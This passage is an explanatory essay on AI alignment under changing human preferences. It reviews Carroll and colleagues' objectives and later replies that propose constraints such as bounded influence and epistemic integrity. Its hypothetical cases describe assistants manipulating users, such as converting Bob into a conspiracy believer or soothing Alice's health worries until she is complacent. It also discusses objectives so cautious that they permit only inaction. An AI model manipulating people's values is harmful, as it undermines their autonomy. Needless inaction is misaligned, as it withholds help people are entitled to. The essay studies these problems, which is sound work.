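$$\text{never show: } 100 - 1100w, \qquad \text{always show: } -1000 + 2000w.$$

Showing the videos becomes the better option once the weight w exceeds about 0.35. If the believer's scores were twice as large, a weight of 0.22 would be enough, so the result depends on whether the two sets of scores share a scale.

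Comparisons can't establish how much someone cares, because a smaller fitted reward gap may only mean that they answer less carefully, as with Marta's tired taps. A believer who answers more consistently than the original Bob would therefore count for more in the average, perhaps without having more at stake.

Carroll and colleagues also tried to avoid weighing people's selves against each other. They drew on a debate about nudges, the small interventions that governments and companies use to steer choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgement afterwards. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could pass this test, and asks for the person's agreement both before and after. Carroll and colleagues extend his condition to a whole policy π and require

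$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

where EU_θ is the expected total score by reward function θ and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, their ParetoUD objective selects one that no other passing policy beats for one version of the person without being worse for another.

This objective does permit some influence. In an example about a man who drinks less water than he wants to, the system may persuade him to aim higher, because every version of him then scores his intake as an improvement. But the objective forbids any action that even one reachable version of the person would score below doing nothing, so it permits only inaction with Bob, Derek and Diana. It would also have stopped the hunter's friends from lending him books if his original self objected strongly enough.

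Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Designers have to choose between adding value only where it is uncontroversial, which may mean doing very little, and deciding for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Their examples are small and use numbers they chose, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product.

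### Later replies

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. If someone's preference changed only because they learned something, the assistant can aim for what they would want if better informed. This would cover a person who wrongly thought a robot could reach the treasure by wrapping around the grid. That approach doesn't help when a person's values change, because the new values may be no better informed than the old ones. The paper instead proposes training assistants to meet society's standards for good assistance. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what the person values, leave hard choices to them, and let their values develop without manipulation.

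This seems closer to how a thoughtful friend would treat Alice or the hunter. But much of the difficulty remains in deciding what counts as "manipulating", and the paper leaves the detailed standards to society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that society's values change too, and studies the problem for whole populations rather than a single user.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply to Carroll and colleagues more directly. They argue that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction and that influence is both unavoidable and often good, so designers should limit it rather than try to eliminate it. Their system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being subject to five constraints:

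- **Inner coherence:** It should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** The person should approve of what happened when they look back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** It may change preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed.
- **Epistemic integrity:** It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
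- **Empowerment:** The less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

These constraints use information that the scores in Bob's and Diana's stories leave out. If the conspiracies are false, epistemic integrity rules out showing them to Bob, but it doesn't stop the trainer from nudging Diana.

Other constraints rule out less than they appear to. Reflective endorsement uses the person's final preferences, so the believing Bob would approve. In a continuation of Alice's story, Carroll and colleagues imagine that her assistant learns to soothe her health worries until she enjoys fast food without guilt. She is then satisfied and no longer feels torn, so the assistant could meet both the inner coherence and reflective endorsement constraints.

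Much therefore depends on bounded influence, which compares the person's expected mental state under the system's policy π with their expected state under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B,$$

where d is a measure of distance and B is the total influence allowed. A further limit applies at each step. The sum resembles a variation budget, but it limits how far the system moves the person away from the baseline, not how much the person changes overall. The hunter could become a vegetarian without using any of the budget if he would have done so anyway.

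The outcome can depend on the baseline, π₀. If π₀ is inaction, turning Bob into a believer uses up budget in every later round. If π₀ is an ordinary news feed that would have converted him anyway, the system can convert him without using any. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, and for an educational system might be a human tutor. They leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits for later work, and report no experiments. To apply such a constraint, a preference learner would at least have to keep a person's old answers after a change and record what it had shown them before it.
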